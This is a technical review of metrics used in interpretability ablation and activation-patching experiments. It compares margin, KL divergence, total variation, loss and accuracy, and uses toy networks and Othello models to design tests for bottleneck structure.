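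Two recent studies also report close agreement between metrics. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traced how adding a vector to a model's activations affects whether it refuses requests, and found that logit difference and a version of KL divergence gave only marginally different results. *Weight Patching* (2026) got nearly identical maps of the important heads and neurons in Llama-3.1-8B from KL divergence and from the similarity of internal activations, though it compared the maps by eye. This agreement is reassuring for ranking components, but metrics that rank components in the same order can still produce curves with different shapes.

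Patching several layers together raises a similar problem. When Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 or 10 layers at once, the peak effect on probability was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. Probability could show such an excess even if the layers' contributions to the margin just added up, because it barely moves until the margin is close to zero. But the excess was typically at least 20 percent across the metrics and corruption methods they tried, so the shape of the probability curve is probably not the whole explanation. They suggest that restoring neighbouring layers together also stops corrupted information from passing between them.

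### Patches that change the margin but not the answer

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied the same task with names. They patched between sentences in which the two names swapped places, with the aim of making GPT-2 small choose the wrong name. They scored each patch by how much it reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the wrong one:

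$$\text{fractional decrease} = 1 - \frac{LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{intact}}}$$

They also counted how often the patched model predicted the wrong name, which they call interchange accuracy.

| What they patched | Average decrease in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in an MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The whole of that MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A residual-stream direction chosen from attention gradients | 111.5% | 45.1% |
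| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A residual-stream direction found by optimisation | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The intact model's average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. The patch in the first row reduces it by 46.7 percent, to about 1.9, or odds of roughly 6.5 to 1, so the prediction rarely changes. But if effects add up, three patches of that size would reduce the difference by 140 percent, about as much as the patch in the last row, which made the model choose the wrong name three times out of four.

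In the row for attention gradients, the average logit difference moved past zero, but the model predicted the wrong name in fewer than half of the cases. Large effects on some sentences may have shifted the average, or the model may sometimes have ranked another word above both names.

A large effect also doesn't prove that the network normally uses what the researcher patched. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model choose the correct name, although one direction inside the layer seemed to control nearly half of the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues explain that this direction combines a part that differs between the two sentences but hardly affects the output with a part that can affect the output but normally hardly varies. Copying the combined direction forces the second part to vary, which has a real effect on the logit difference, but one that the network doesn't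 normally produce. When they removed the first part, the decrease in the logit difference shrank to 13.5 percent.

Damage that has nothing to do with the answer can also change the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that in the corrupted run, the model usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely breaks the model also reduces that answer's lead. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, a patch that halves every logit moves it from −4 to −2. The patch would score 0.25 without adding any information about the right answer. In an ablation, the same halving would lower the difference from 4 to 2 and look like lost evidence for the right answer.

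*Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules in a prompt, guards against this by reporting two numbers for each patch. The first is the probability that the patch switches the model between two candidate answers, counting a switch only if the answers still have a combined probability of at least 0.30. The second is a graded score with the same form as Zhang and Nanda's normalised logit difference. The graded score would not be enough alone, because a patch that makes both answers equally unlikely scores 0.5 when the logit differences in the two runs are equal and opposite.

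Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, plotted the effects of the same patches in both logits and probabilities while studying how models answer multiple-choice questions. Logits can show that a component pushes an option down even when that option's probability is already close to zero. Probabilities show how the options compare with every other token the model could produce, and make it easier to compare models with different logit scales.

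### Percentages of the original performance

Researchers often express the result of an ablation as a percentage of the intact model's performance. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined this practice in tests of circuits, the small sets of components thought to perform a task. A common test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures the percentage of the intact model's logit difference that remains. This "faithfulness" score is different from the normalised-logit score used for arithmetic neurons.

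The best-known circuit for the task with names scored 87 percent in the original study, which replaced the activations of whole components with their averages at chosen token positions. Ablating the connections between components instead of whole components raised the score. Using activations from another input lowered it, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave the same circuit scores above 100 percent or below zero, even though the metric was always the logit difference.

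The score also depends on whether percentages are taken before or after averaging. The original study averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took a percentage. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they took a percentage for each prompt and then averaged. For example, three prompts might have logit differences of 4, 4 and 0.1 in the intact model and 3, 3 and 1 in the ablated one. The ratio of the averages is 86 percent, but the percentages for each prompt are 75, 75 and 1,000, which average 383 percent. In Miller and colleagues' data, a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

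An ablation curve of the average percentage of performance remaining has the same weakness, because it can jump when an ablation affects a few prompts on which the intact model had almost no preference. Zhang and Nanda found a related problem in an arithmetic metric that divides by the correct answer's probability in the corrupted run. The metric produced an extremely sharp peak, largely because that probability was tiny.

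Miller and colleagues also show that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They used a small transformer compiled from a program that reports the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only each token's position. Positions are the same for every input, so the connection matters under zero ablation but not under resampling. Whether it belongs to the circuit depends on whether finding the position counts as part of the task.

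### Changing answers and steady accuracy

People who compress a model usually want the smaller version to behave like the original. *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, by Dutta and colleagues, therefore distinguishes capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, from distance metrics, which compare the compressed model with the original. Under six quantization methods, accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6 percent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have made it 43 percent higher on MMLU.

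Dutta and colleagues also removed layers from the end of Llama2-13b, one at a time. The number of changed answers on MMLU rose almost linearly, while accuracy barely changed. Gromov and colleagues found that accuracy stayed flat before dropping sharply, and the number of changed answers may have been rising steadily during that flat stretch too.

The two kinds of change cancel out so well partly because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so a larger share of their wrong answers change. This makes up for the wrong answers that change to another wrong option. In Llama2-70b, the top option led the runner-up by an average of 0.76 in probability when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One four-bit method changed 5.0 percent of this model's right answers on MMLU and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. If the model had started with 600 right answers out of 1,000, it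 would lose 30 of them and change 53 of its 400 wrong answers. Accuracy would stay level if 30 of those 53 became right. That is more than the one in three expected by chance, but the right option is often the model's second choice.

Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because the loss may rise on some tokens and fall on others. KL divergence can't cancel across tokens because it is never negative. Dutta and colleagues found that KL divergence and the share of changed answers had a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU. A rank correlation shows that two quantities rise together, but not whether one is proportional to the other, its square or its square root.

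### How many decisions a divergence changes

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, by Beatriz Felicio, measures that relation. Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using nine kinds of alteration that included quantization, weight pruning, random noise and layer removal. Each copy and its intact original predicted every token from the same preceding text. Felicio averaged KL divergence and total variation over all positions and counted how often the top token flipped, including from one wrong token to another.

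The share of flips was close to the total variation. Their median ratio was 1.05, and 95 percent of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.10 therefore usually means about 10 percent of the model's top choices have changed.

KL divergence has a less direct relation to flips:

$$\text{share of flips} \approx \kappa \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The factor $\kappa$ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565, depending on the model and the text, so a KL divergence of 0.01 nats could mean that from 1.3 to 5.7 percent of top choices had changed.

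Most of this variation comes from averaging over tokens before taking the square root. If each of 100 tokens in a text has a KL divergence of 0.01, the average divergence is 0.01 and the average square root is 0.1. If one token has a divergence of 1 and the others have none, the average divergence is still 0.01, but the average square root is only 0.01, and the text will have far fewer flips. School maths solutions resemble the second case because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. In ordinary text, the divergence is spread more evenly.

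KL divergence is therefore more reliable within one experiment than between experiments. Felicio took pairs of altered copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10 percent and checked whether the copy with the lower flip rate also had the lower divergence. For one model on one text, KL divergence put 0.2 percent of the pairs in the wrong order. Across models and texts, it put 11 percent in the wrong order, compared with 1 percent for total variation.

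Felicio also wrote down predictions before testing eight of the models on computer code. The median ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight, while three predictions about KL divergence each failed for at least half of the models. In a later test on three new models, the ratio fell to 0.91 for one of them on code, so it doesn't always stay that close to 1.

There is also an exact link between a flip and total variation. If the intact model's top token leads another by $\delta$ in probability, the other token can overtake it only if

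$$\mathrm{TV} \geq \frac{\delta}{2}$$

As with logits, the gap narrows both when the top token loses probability and when its rival gains it. Neither change can exceed the total variation, so the top token can change only if the total variation is at least half the gap, or 0.15 if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. But total variation can be large without any change in the top token.

Felicio's altered copies typically had only 16 percent of the flips that this bound allows when summed over a text, so the ratio near 1 must come from how the damage is distributed. A simplified case with two competing tokens shows how. Let $\rho$ be the density of margins near zero, and let the damage shift every margin by a small amount $d$, up as often as down. The top choice flips where the margin was below $d$ and the shift was downward, which is a share $\rho d/2$ of positions. The probability $p$ at each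 position changes by about $d\,p(1-p)$, and adding this up over all the margins also gives $\rho d/2$.

That argument holds only if margins shift in both directions. If an ablation pushed every margin down by $d$, the share of flips would double to $\rho d$ and the total variation would stay the same, so the ratio would be 2. In Felicio's experiments, the shifts at positions with small margins were downward 50.4 percent of the time in the median case, and no kind of alteration differed noticeably from the others. Ablating a component because it supports a particular answer could have quite different effects, and Felicio did not test single heads or neurons.

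Removing layers, the alteration most like an ablation curve, fitted the shared pattern worst. It caused about 5.5 percent fewer flips than predicted by the KL divergence curve from the other methods. The discrepancy is small, but it is based on only 24 of the 802 copies.

### Why a curve of KL divergence bends upward

The square root in Felicio's formula has a direct consequence for ablation curves. When damage changes the logits $z$ by small amounts $\Delta z$,

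$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)$$

where the variance weights each token by its probability $p$ in the intact model. Doubling every change in the logits quadruples the KL divergence. Total variation and the margin change only in proportion to the logits, so they roughly double.

The table shows this for two options. The intact margin is 2, and each removal lowers it by 0.5.

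| Removals | Margin | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.067 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.168 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.38 | 0.328 | 0.57 |

The fourth removal accounts for 49 percent of the total rise in KL divergence, 32 percent of the rise in total variation and 25 percent of the fall in the margin. Every removal did the same damage, but a reader who saw only the KL curve might conclude that the network withstands the first removals and then starts to fail. The square root of KL divergence rises in nearly equal steps here. When averaging over many tokens, it is better to take the square root at each token first, because otherwise a change in how the damage is spread over the tokens would distort the curve.

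The same reasoning applies to cross-entropy loss when a model is close to the best possible predictor. If the text followed the intact model's probabilities, the expected rise in loss would equal the KL divergence. Othello-GPT's probabilities nearly match those of random games, so its loss on them should also rise slowly at first and then faster, even if the damage increases steadily.

The upward bend in KL divergence depends on the removals pushing the logits in the same direction. If they push in unrelated directions, the variances of those pushes add, so KL divergence rises in a straight line and total variation grows roughly as the square root of the number of removals. If each removal affects a different set of tokens, the averages of both metrics rise in a straight line. Steady damage can therefore produce a straight KL curve as well as a bent one, depending on how the removals' effects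 combine.

These growth rates hold only for fairly small changes. In Felicio's data, the square-root relation was accurate up to a KL divergence of about 0.25 nats and increasingly underestimated flips beyond that. With weights stored in two bits, KL divergence reached 8 to 18 nats and 94 to 100 percent of top choices changed. The collapses that follow the removal of a few critical neurons are often this severe, so the quadratic formula can't explain them. Total variation can't exceed 1, so in this range its curve flattens however much worse the network gets.

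### Equal divergence with unequal harm

A distance metric shows how much the output has changed, but not whether the change matters. Felicio compared two pruning methods on Gemma-3-4B at the same KL divergence (0.10 nats on school maths text) and nearly the same flip rate. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while pruning with Wanda raised it by 4.8 points. One possible reason is that some flips only change the wording of a solution, while others change a number that the rest of the solution depends on. Felicio also measured both models on the same preceding text at every token, so the measurements leave out errors that build on earlier errors.

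Another reason average loss can be a poor guide to performance is that a few badly predicted tokens can dominate it. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 120 invented facts and tested it on new phrasings of the questions. Between the fifth and twelfth passes through the training data, the mean loss rose by 60 percent while the median stayed close to zero, and the share of wrong answers rose only from 12.4 to 15.2 percent. Over all twelve passes, the share of wrong answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the median loss and 0.27 with the mean.

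Guo and colleagues saw a similar split when they trained small models to imitate different shares of another model's predictions. The model that imitated only the five most likely tokens had the worst mean loss and the best median loss, and an AI judge gave its stories the highest average score. But when models differed only in size, learning rate or length of training, mean and median loss ranked them the same way in 96 percent of comparisons. None of these experiments involved ablation, so it is unclear how often the two metrics would give different results on an ablation curve.

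Replacing the mean with the median would also create a new threshold. Suppose a text has 100 tokens with a loss of 0.1 nats each, and every removal raises the loss of four more tokens to 7. The mean rises by about 0.28 nats at each removal. The median stays at 0.1 for twelve removals and jumps to 7 at the thirteenth, when more than half of the tokens have been affected.

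## Choosing metrics for a test of bottleneck structure

A metric suits a bottleneck test if its values distinguish a network with a bottleneck from one without. This is easy to check with two invented networks, because their structure is known in advance.

### Two networks with the same average margin

Network A has ten independent rules, each contributing 0.5 to a total margin of 5. Network B also has ten components, but one shared component contributes the whole margin and the other nine add nothing. A researcher removes $k$ components at random and scores each network on a two-option question, counting a margin of zero as wrong.

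In Network A, the margin is always $5 - 0.5k$. In Network B, the margin is 5 if the shared part survives, which happens with probability $1 - k/10$, and 0 otherwise, so its average is also $5 - 0.5k$.

| Components removed | Mean margin, A and B | Accuracy, A | Mean accuracy, B | Loss, A (nats) | Mean loss, B (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 100% | 70% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
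| 5 | 2.5 | 100% | 50% | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 100% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Accuracy makes Network A look as if it has a bottleneck and hides the real one in Network B. In A, accuracy stays at 100 percent until the last rule is removed, while in B it falls in a straight line. Loss is misleading in the same direction, since its largest step is 32 percent of the total rise in A and 10 percent in B. The mean margin doesn't distinguish the two networks.

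Removing components one at a time does distinguish the two networks. Each of the ten removals lowers the margin by 0.5 in Network A, while in Network B one removal lowers it by 5 and the other nine have no effect. Separate runs of random removals also reveal the difference. After five removals, the margin in A is 2.5 in every run, while in B it is 5 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half. Ten runs are nearly always enough, because the chance that all ten give the same result in B is about 0.2 percent.

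The mean margin doesn't distinguish network A from network B because averaging over runs hides how abrupt each run is, much as averaging over training seeds can hide two clusters of outcomes. The averaged margin curve has an abruptness of 0.1 for both networks, but the individual runs have an abruptness of 0.1 in A and 1 in B. Calculating abruptness for each run and then averaging the results is better because it preserves this difference.

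The order of removal matters only in Network B. If the strongest component is removed first, B's margin drops to zero at once. If it is removed last, the margin stays at 5 through the first nine removals. Network A's margin falls along the same line in any order. A large gap between these orders shows that the components contribute unequally, but that alone doesn't establish a bottleneck.

Testing for additivity also can't distinguish the two networks, because the effects of separate removals add up exactly in both when measured on the margin scale. A bottleneck therefore doesn't have to involve any interaction between components.

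### Unequal rules, pairs and backups

Real networks are less tidy than A and B, so the next table adds three variants, all with ten components and an intact margin of 5. In the first, one rule adds 2.3 and the other nine add 0.3 each. In the second, the rules are correlated in five pairs, and each pair adds 1 only if both members survive. In the third, the shared part has a dormant copy that takes over completely when the original is removed.

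| Network | Effects of single removals | Sum of those effects | Margin after five random removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, equal rules | Ten of 0.5 | 5 | Always 2.5 |
| Unequal rules | One of 2.3, nine of 0.3 | 5 | 3.5 or 1.5, equally often |
| Paired rules | Ten of 1 | 10 | 0 (13%), 1 (63%) or 2 (24%) |
| B, one shared part | One of 5, nine of 0 | 5 | 5 or 0, equally often |
| Shared part with a backup | Ten of 0 | 0 | 5 (78%) or 0 (22%) |

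The network with unequal rules also produces two clusters of runs, so two clusters alone don't establish a bottleneck. The positions of the clusters matter more, because a bottleneck should put one near the intact margin and the other near zero.

A case from real language models falls somewhere between unequal rules and Network B. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge statements true or false. In Llama-3-8B, giving one neuron the value it takes on the opposite statement removed 53 percent of the model's total lead for the right verdict. This intervention both removes evidence for the right verdict and adds evidence for the wrong one. If the response is linear, removing only the neuron's evidence for the right verdict would have reduced the lead by about half as much, so the neuron is very important but isn't solely responsible for the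 verdict.

For paired rules, the effects of removing each part alone add up to twice the intact margin, because removing either member of a pair destroys what both contribute. For the shared part with a backup, they add up to zero. Comparing this sum with the damage from removing everything takes little compute and detects both problems, as long as the metric is the margin.

Removing components one at a time can't find a dormant backup. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component under any score that measures components separately in the intact model. They propose removing the main components and measuring how much each remaining component's effect grows. In the example, removing the backup has no effect while the original is present, but an effect of 5 once the original is gone.

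Gong and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, using the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Removing the three main heads lowered the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. When the researchers ranked heads by the growth in their effects, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. When they ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, this figure was 60 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance.

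Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the compensation comes from components that already suppress the answer and suppress it less when the evidence for it weakens, rather than from a dormant part. To check this, they varied the strength of the important neurons' signal. On their scale, 1 is the intact signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the signal from the opposite statement.

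Of the 81 downstream directions examined, 68 responded reliably, and the response was close to a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls to some level. Lines fitted at 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the halfway points with a median error of 9 percent of each direction's range. A sudden response between those points is still possible, but it would have to be small.

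Partial removal of this kind helps find switches inside a network, but it doesn't reveal a bottleneck. Scaling down the shared part of Network B reduces the margin smoothly to zero, with a margin of 2.5 at half strength.

### What each metric shows

The table gives the share of Network A's total damage that each metric shows after five of the ten removals. The true share is half.

| Metric | What it captures | Where it flattens | Do effects add? | Damage shown after five removals |
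|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | The right answer's lead over its strongest rival | Nowhere | Yes, if components don't interact and the rival stays the same | 50% |
| Log-probability | The right answer against all alternatives | When the answer is nearly certain | Roughly, once the probability is low | 11% |
| Loss | Log-probability with its sign reversed, averaged over tokens | When the tokens are nearly certain | As for log-probability | 11% |
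| Brier score | The squared error of the probabilities | When the answer is nearly certain or nearly ruled out | No | 2% |
| KL divergence | Any change from the intact output | While changes are small | No | 8% |
| Total variation | Any change from the intact output | When the answer is nearly certain, and near its limit of 1 | Only for small changes in the same direction | 14% |
| Accuracy | Whether the right answer ranks first | Everywhere except at the threshold | No | 0% |

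For Network B, every metric in the table averages 50 percent. B is always either intact or broken, so changing the metric changes only the values assigned to those two states. A researcher can also check for this pattern by rescaling each averaged curve to run from 0 to 1 and plotting the curves together. If the curves for margin, loss and Brier score coincide, the network is probably switching between two states. If they separate, the damage passes through intermediate values.

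This check still doesn't show that the questions share a part. If each of ten questions depends entirely on its own rule, each question is either intact or broken, exactly as in Network B. The rescaled curves then coincide even though there is no bottleneck.

The margin is the best main metric for this test because its curve stays straight when components contribute independently. It needs to be paired with log-probability, since the right option can stay ahead of the listed alternatives even when most of the model's probability has moved to tokens outside the list. KL divergence and total variation are better for measuring general damage on unrelated text. They respond to both helpful and harmful changes, and their growth depends on whether the removals push the output in the same direction. The Brier score is the least useful continuous metric here because it registers almost none of the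 early damage in a confident network.

### Legal moves in Othello

Othello positions usually have no single correct move, so the ordinary margin doesn't apply. The simplest substitute is whether the network's top move is legal. Li and colleagues found that the top move was illegal 5.17 percent of the time for a network trained on championship games, a much higher rate than for one trained on random games. Even an untrained network sometimes chose a legal move, so the lowest score to expect is above zero. More seriously, the top move can stay legal after the network has lost most of the rules behind the other moves.

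Average legality can also hide weaknesses in an intact network. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models. Those with the largest training sets chose legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time on test games. But an opponent that chose its own legal moves to provoke illegal replies forced one of these models into an illegal move in 97 percent of games. An ablation test should therefore include difficult positions, where slight damage is more likely to show.

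Measuring legality over a whole game has the same problem as exact match, because one illegal move makes the whole game count as a failure. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), an Othello network played 1,000 games by sampling its own moves, and 885 stayed legal throughout. That corresponds to an error on about 0.2 percent of moves. Halving or doubling the error rate per move would change the share of legal games much more than the share of legal moves.

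The total probability on legal moves is a better measure than the top move, but it says nothing about how the network divides that probability. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, use a score that does. They trained transformers on several games with Othello-like rules and defined

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, U)}$$

where $P$ is the correct distribution over moves, $Q$ is the network's distribution and $U$ gives every move the same probability. A perfect network scores 1 and uniform guessing scores 0. This makes positions more comparable than raw loss does, because a loss of 2 nats is nearly perfect with seven legal moves but poor when only one move is legal.

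Here are four possible outputs for a position with ten legal moves out of 65, counting a pass as a move. In the third row, five legal moves have a probability of 0.0004 each and the other five share the rest.

| Output | Top move legal | Probability on legal moves | Alpha score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability on the ten legal moves | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half of the probability spread over illegal moves | Yes | 0.50 | 0.63 |
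| Five legal moves almost forgotten | Yes | 1.00 | −0.29 |
| Equal probability on all 65 moves | Tie | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Which of the two kinds of damage looks worse depends on the metric. The network in the third row is undamaged by legal probability but worse than guessing by the alpha score. Chawla and colleagues describe a negative score as confidently wrong, but this network almost never plays an illegal move. Its only error is to give almost no probability to half of the legal moves, which is the kind of damage one would expect from losing separate rules.

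For any one position, the alpha score is the loss on a different scale, so its damage curve has the same flat start and steeper fall. The score has no lower limit, and Chawla and colleagues recorded an average of −2.9 in one experiment. Positions with many legal moves count more heavily, because uniform guessing is less bad there and so the score's denominator is smaller. The same KL divergence lowers the score about 3.5 times as much with 20 legal moves as with one.

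Averages can miss damage that affects only a few positions. One of the MetaOthello networks had learned two games with the same rule for legal moves but different rules for flipping discs. Ablating the components that determine which game applies lowered the probability on valid moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability on moves valid only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. The fall in probability on valid moves is also substantial on a log-odds scale, from 6.9 to 3.3.

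A margin for each legal move, such as its logit minus the highest logit among the illegal moves, would suit a bottleneck test better than any of these totals. It needs no probability threshold for deciding whether the network recognises a move, a choice that Balogh and Jelasity criticise as arbitrary in an earlier test. It also shows whether ablation affects all the legal moves together. All ten margins fall if probability shifts evenly onto illegal moves, but only five fall if the network stops recognising five of the legal moves.

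### Joint damage across tasks

In a hypothetical Network C, ten components each write a tenth of one internal state that every task reads. Removing each component lowers the margin on every task by 0.5. On any one question, Network C gives the same results as Network A in every run and on every metric. A smooth curve alone therefore does not rule out a distributed world model.

A researcher can tell networks A and C apart only by measuring several tasks. If tasks have their own rules, removing a component harms one or a few tasks. If they share a distributed state, removing nearly any component harms all of them a little. A table of the damage, with a row for each component and a column for each task, would show the difference if its entries are comparable.

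Another approach is to remove many random sets of components and see whether the same sets harm different tasks. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested all 16.8 million combinations of the 24 units in one layer of a small network that answers 36 kinds of question about animals. This took nearly 100 GPU-hours. One of their measures is the correlation between two tasks' accuracy across the same removals.

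That correlation partly reflects the number of units removed, because most tasks get worse as more are removed. Even tasks with entirely separate rules could therefore correlate. Holding the number of removals fixed solves this problem. Tasks with separate rules should then show a correlation near zero or slightly below it, since removing more of one task's rules leaves more of another's intact. A shared state should give a positive correlation, provided some of its components matter more than others.

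In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the most important 0.1 percent of neurons, then replaced those neurons' activations while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

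This is good evidence that the tasks don't all depend equally on one set of neurons, but it doesn't mean that damage is ten times as great within a domain as outside it. If every question starts with a margin of 3, and a removal lowers the margin by 4 on tasks in the same domain and by 2 on others, accuracy falls by 100 points within the domain and not at all outside it, although the damage differs only by a factor of two.

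The ratio also shrank as Han and colleagues removed more neurons. In Qwen2.5-32B, it fell from 12.9 with the top 0.05 percent removed to 2.6 with the top 5 percent removed. They attribute this to neurons further down the ranking being less specialised. A threshold could produce the same trend, because damage outside the domain would show up only after more neurons were removed. Measuring margins on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

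The type of replacement also limits the result. Each replacement value came from a slightly altered version of the question with a different correct answer. Like any resample ablation, this would miss a shared component that has the same value on both versions. The replacement also pushes the model towards the wrong answer, as at −1 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale. For formal reasoning in Qwen2.5-32B, it lowered accuracy within the domain by 32.9 points, compared with 8.0 for mean ablation and 6.2 for zero ablation. All three methods still did more damage within the domain than outside it.

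Tasks also differ in how much accuracy they can lose. Han and colleagues count an item as correct only if the model handles both versions, so guessing scores 25 percent, and they include only tasks that reach 60 percent. A drop of 25.9 points would erase 74 percent of the margin above guessing for a task at that minimum (35 points), but 35 percent of the margin for a task with a perfect score (75 points). Average accuracy was similar across the four domains, so this difference matters more for individual tasks than for the main comparison.

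Garg deals with the same problem in probing by measuring where a score falls between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score possible from simpler information alone, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. Garg calls the distance between them headroom. In probes of a model of gene activity, raw scores of 0.81 and 0.57 on two datasets covered similar shares of the headroom, 57 and 52 percent, because the floors were 0.60 and 0.13.

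For ablation, the intact model's score can serve as the ceiling:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{score after removal} - \text{floor}}{\text{intact score} - \text{floor}}$$

If a model's accuracy on a four-option task falls from 85 to 55 percent, it keeps half of its accuracy above chance. The same is true if its accuracy on a two-option task falls from 90 to 70 percent, although the raw drops are 30 and 20 points. If the researcher mistakenly set chance at 25 percent instead of 50 for the two-option task, the model would seem to keep 69 percent.

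Some tests need a floor above uniform guessing. One is a test for a full board representation in Othello, because a network that represents which squares are occupied but not who owns the discs should already beat guessing. An ablation that inserts evidence for the wrong answer can push accuracy below guessing, which makes the share kept negative. Dividing each task's average loss of margin by its average intact margin gives tasks a common unit, but neither kind of rescaling removes the flat stretch from an accuracy curve.

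### A procedure

Before removing anything, the researcher should choose the tasks, the components, the replacement values, the main metric and the floor for each task. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the scores. The researcher should also define what result would count as a bottleneck, such as a removal that eliminates at least half of the margin on every task. Any such cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but choosing it after seeing the results makes it easier to fit the conclusion to the data.

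The number of runs needed depends on how likely a random set is to include a single shared part. If each run removes a random 2 percent of the components, the part has a 64 percent chance of being removed at least once in 50 runs and a 95 percent chance in 150. Removing more components per run raises that chance but also causes more general damage, so it makes sense to test several set sizes. It also makes sense to save the margin on every question in every run.

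Researchers also need to check that the ablation removed the information the network uses. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) trained classifiers to recognise images by the shape, outline and layout of their parts in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. After they removed the directions that encoded one of these features, a probe could mostly no longer detect it. The classifier still used the feature far more accurately than chance, and removing further directions damaged the other features too. A result of "no joint damage" could likewise mean that the ablation missed the state the network uses.

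Balogh and Jelasity found a related problem in their chess models, where the directions that mattered for a board probe were almost unrelated to those that mattered for the next move. One safeguard is to edit the proposed state first and confirm that the predictions change accordingly. Another is to run the whole analysis on small networks with known structures, including one each like A, B and C.

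Removing a proposed shared part should do more joint damage than removing other sets of the same size at similar depths. Gong and colleagues used a strict version of this control, searching 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so the result depended on which heads were missing rather than the amount of damage.

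The researcher should also repeat the key removals using average values and values from other inputs instead of zeros, since zeroing a part that only keeps activations stable can cause joint damage. If single removals do little, the researcher can use conditional removals to look for backups. For Othello, *From States to Dynamics* makes a useful comparison by replacing one move in a game with an illegal move and with two other legal ones. The legal replacements show how much the network's output varies between legal games.

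These plots would then separate the main possibilities:

| Plot | Separate rules | One shared part | State spread over many parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of margin lost on each task after each single removal | Each part affects a few tasks | One part affects every task | Many parts affect every task slightly |
| Margins of separate runs with the same number removed | Mostly one cluster per task | Two clusters, near intact and near zero | One cluster |
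| Correlation between tasks across those runs | Near zero or slightly negative | Strongly positive | Positive |
| Mean margin against number removed | Gradual | Gradual | Gradual |

A backup component would hide the evidence for a single shared part in the first plot, so that plot needs a second version made with the strongest components already removed. Accuracy can go in a separate panel for readers who want to know when the network stops being useful.
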